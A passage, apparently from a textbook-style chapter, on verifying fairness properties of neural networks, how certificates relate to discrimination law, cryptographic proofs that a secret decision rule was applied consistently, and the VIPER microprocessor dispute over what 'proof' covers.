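Biswas and Rajan (2023) built Fairify, a verifier for such fairness properties, and tested it on 25 networks, each with at most a few hundred neurons, trained on data about census income, German credit and bank marketing. Fairify divides the input space into parts and uses interval bounds to find neurons that always output zero in a given part. It removes those neurons and passes the smaller network to a logic solver. Fairify certified some parts, found pairs of people whom the network treated differently in others, and ran out of time on the rest. A certificate for one part doesn't show that the network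 is fair in the others.

Other people's data may also differ slightly, so a verifier might let z change a little. But requiring exactly equal decisions would then be as unrealistic as literal global robustness. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) instead require that similar people's scores differ by at most δ. They computed such guarantees on four datasets. They also trained networks using this requirement and report that these were orders of magnitude fairer by this measure than networks from earlier methods.

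The choice of δ can hide a disadvantage for one group. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.5 according to

score = 0.6·income + 0.4·savings + 0.1·group,

where income and savings range from 0 to 1, and group is 1 for the favoured group and 0 for the other. If similar applicants may differ by up to 0.05 in income and in savings, their scores can differ by at most 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.15. A certificate for δ = 0.2 is therefore correct. Yet if two applicants each get 0.45 from income and savings, the lender approves the one in the favoured group and refuses the other. The simpler property would expose this, because it compares applicants who differ only in their group.

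Discrimination law covers more than such pairs. Under EU law, a rule that looks neutral can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation shows that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The US Supreme Court applied a similar idea to employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high-school diploma and test scores without showing that either was related to the work. Neither requirement mentioned race, so both would satisfy the simpler fairness property.

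A group-fairness check, such as the one with Markov chains described earlier, can measure the disadvantage, but it can't establish whether the rule is necessary or whether a less harmful one would work. Disability law can also require unequal treatment. An employer may have to give an applicant with a disability more time for a test, and a formula that ignores disability would count this as a violation.

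Certificates are still useful evidence in such cases. If someone claims that the network itself changed its answer because of recorded race, a proof of the simpler property over all possible applicants can refute it.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

A certificate is hard to use in a dispute if the organisation won't reveal the network. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed a way for people to check procedural regularity, which means that an organisation fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. They argued that publishing the source code is often undesirable and may not establish this, since nobody can tell from the code alone whether the organisation ran it.

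Their proposal combines program verification with two tools from cryptography. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the organisation publishes a string of characters that fixes the rule without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a loan, the process could work as follows:

1. The lender verifies that its rule has any required properties, such as ignoring race.
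2. Before taking applications, it publishes a commitment to the rule.
3. It commits to each applicant's data.
4. With each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives that decision.
5. If a court orders it, the lender opens the commitments, and the court checks that they match the rule and data in evidence.

Committing to a rule prevents the lender from inventing a different one after a complaint, but the lender can still choose the most convenient of several sufficient reasons, because all of them can be true of that rule.

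*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) later applied the idea to neural networks. It combines a fairness verifier with zero-knowledge proofs, so a customer can check a fairness certificate while the company keeps its network secret.

The main criticism is that a lender can apply an unfair rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues recognised that procedural regularity alone is not enough, and discussed ways to build fairness requirements into a system's design. Pauline Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that such design tools can't replace audits of the outcomes. Developers may not foresee how a rule will affect a protected group, and a cryptographic proof establishes only what they thought to specify. Her objection is strongest for indirect discrimination, which often becomes visible only after many decisions. It has less force when the complaint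 is that an official secretly made an exception, because the proof rules that out.

### The VIPER dispute

Buyers can also misunderstand how much a proof covers. In the 1980s, researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, part of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems whose failure could kill people. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells its history in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

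The designers described the processor at several levels of detail. The top level specified what each instruction should do. The next described the processor's main steps, the one after that was a diagram of its functional blocks, and the last showed the logic gates that a manufacturer would put on a chip. A complete proof of the design would have to show that each level matches the one above it.

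Avra Cohn, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a theorem prover to prove that the second level matched the first. She completed only part of the proof for the block level. The designers used a systematic form of simulation instead of a formal proof to connect the blocks to the gates. Cohn warned in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that a proof can concern only a description of a chip, not the physical chip.

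Publicity for VIPER presented it as a commercially available microprocessor with a proof that the chip met its specification. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who reviewed the work for NASA, found that the designers had simulated VIPER extensively and verified parts of it, but had not formally proved the whole design.

The disagreement was partly about the word "proof". Some engineers argued that it shouldn't be reserved for formal derivations that a computer can check, since most published mathematics doesn't meet that standard. They thought a careful argument supported by systematic simulation could count. Even so, a buyer who expected a formal proof from the specification down to the gates would have been misled, because no such proof existed.

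Charter Technologies, a small British company that had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented what had been proved and that the company had lost money as a result. The ministry contested the suit. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on whether the ministry's statements were false or what a seller must do before calling a design mathematically proven.
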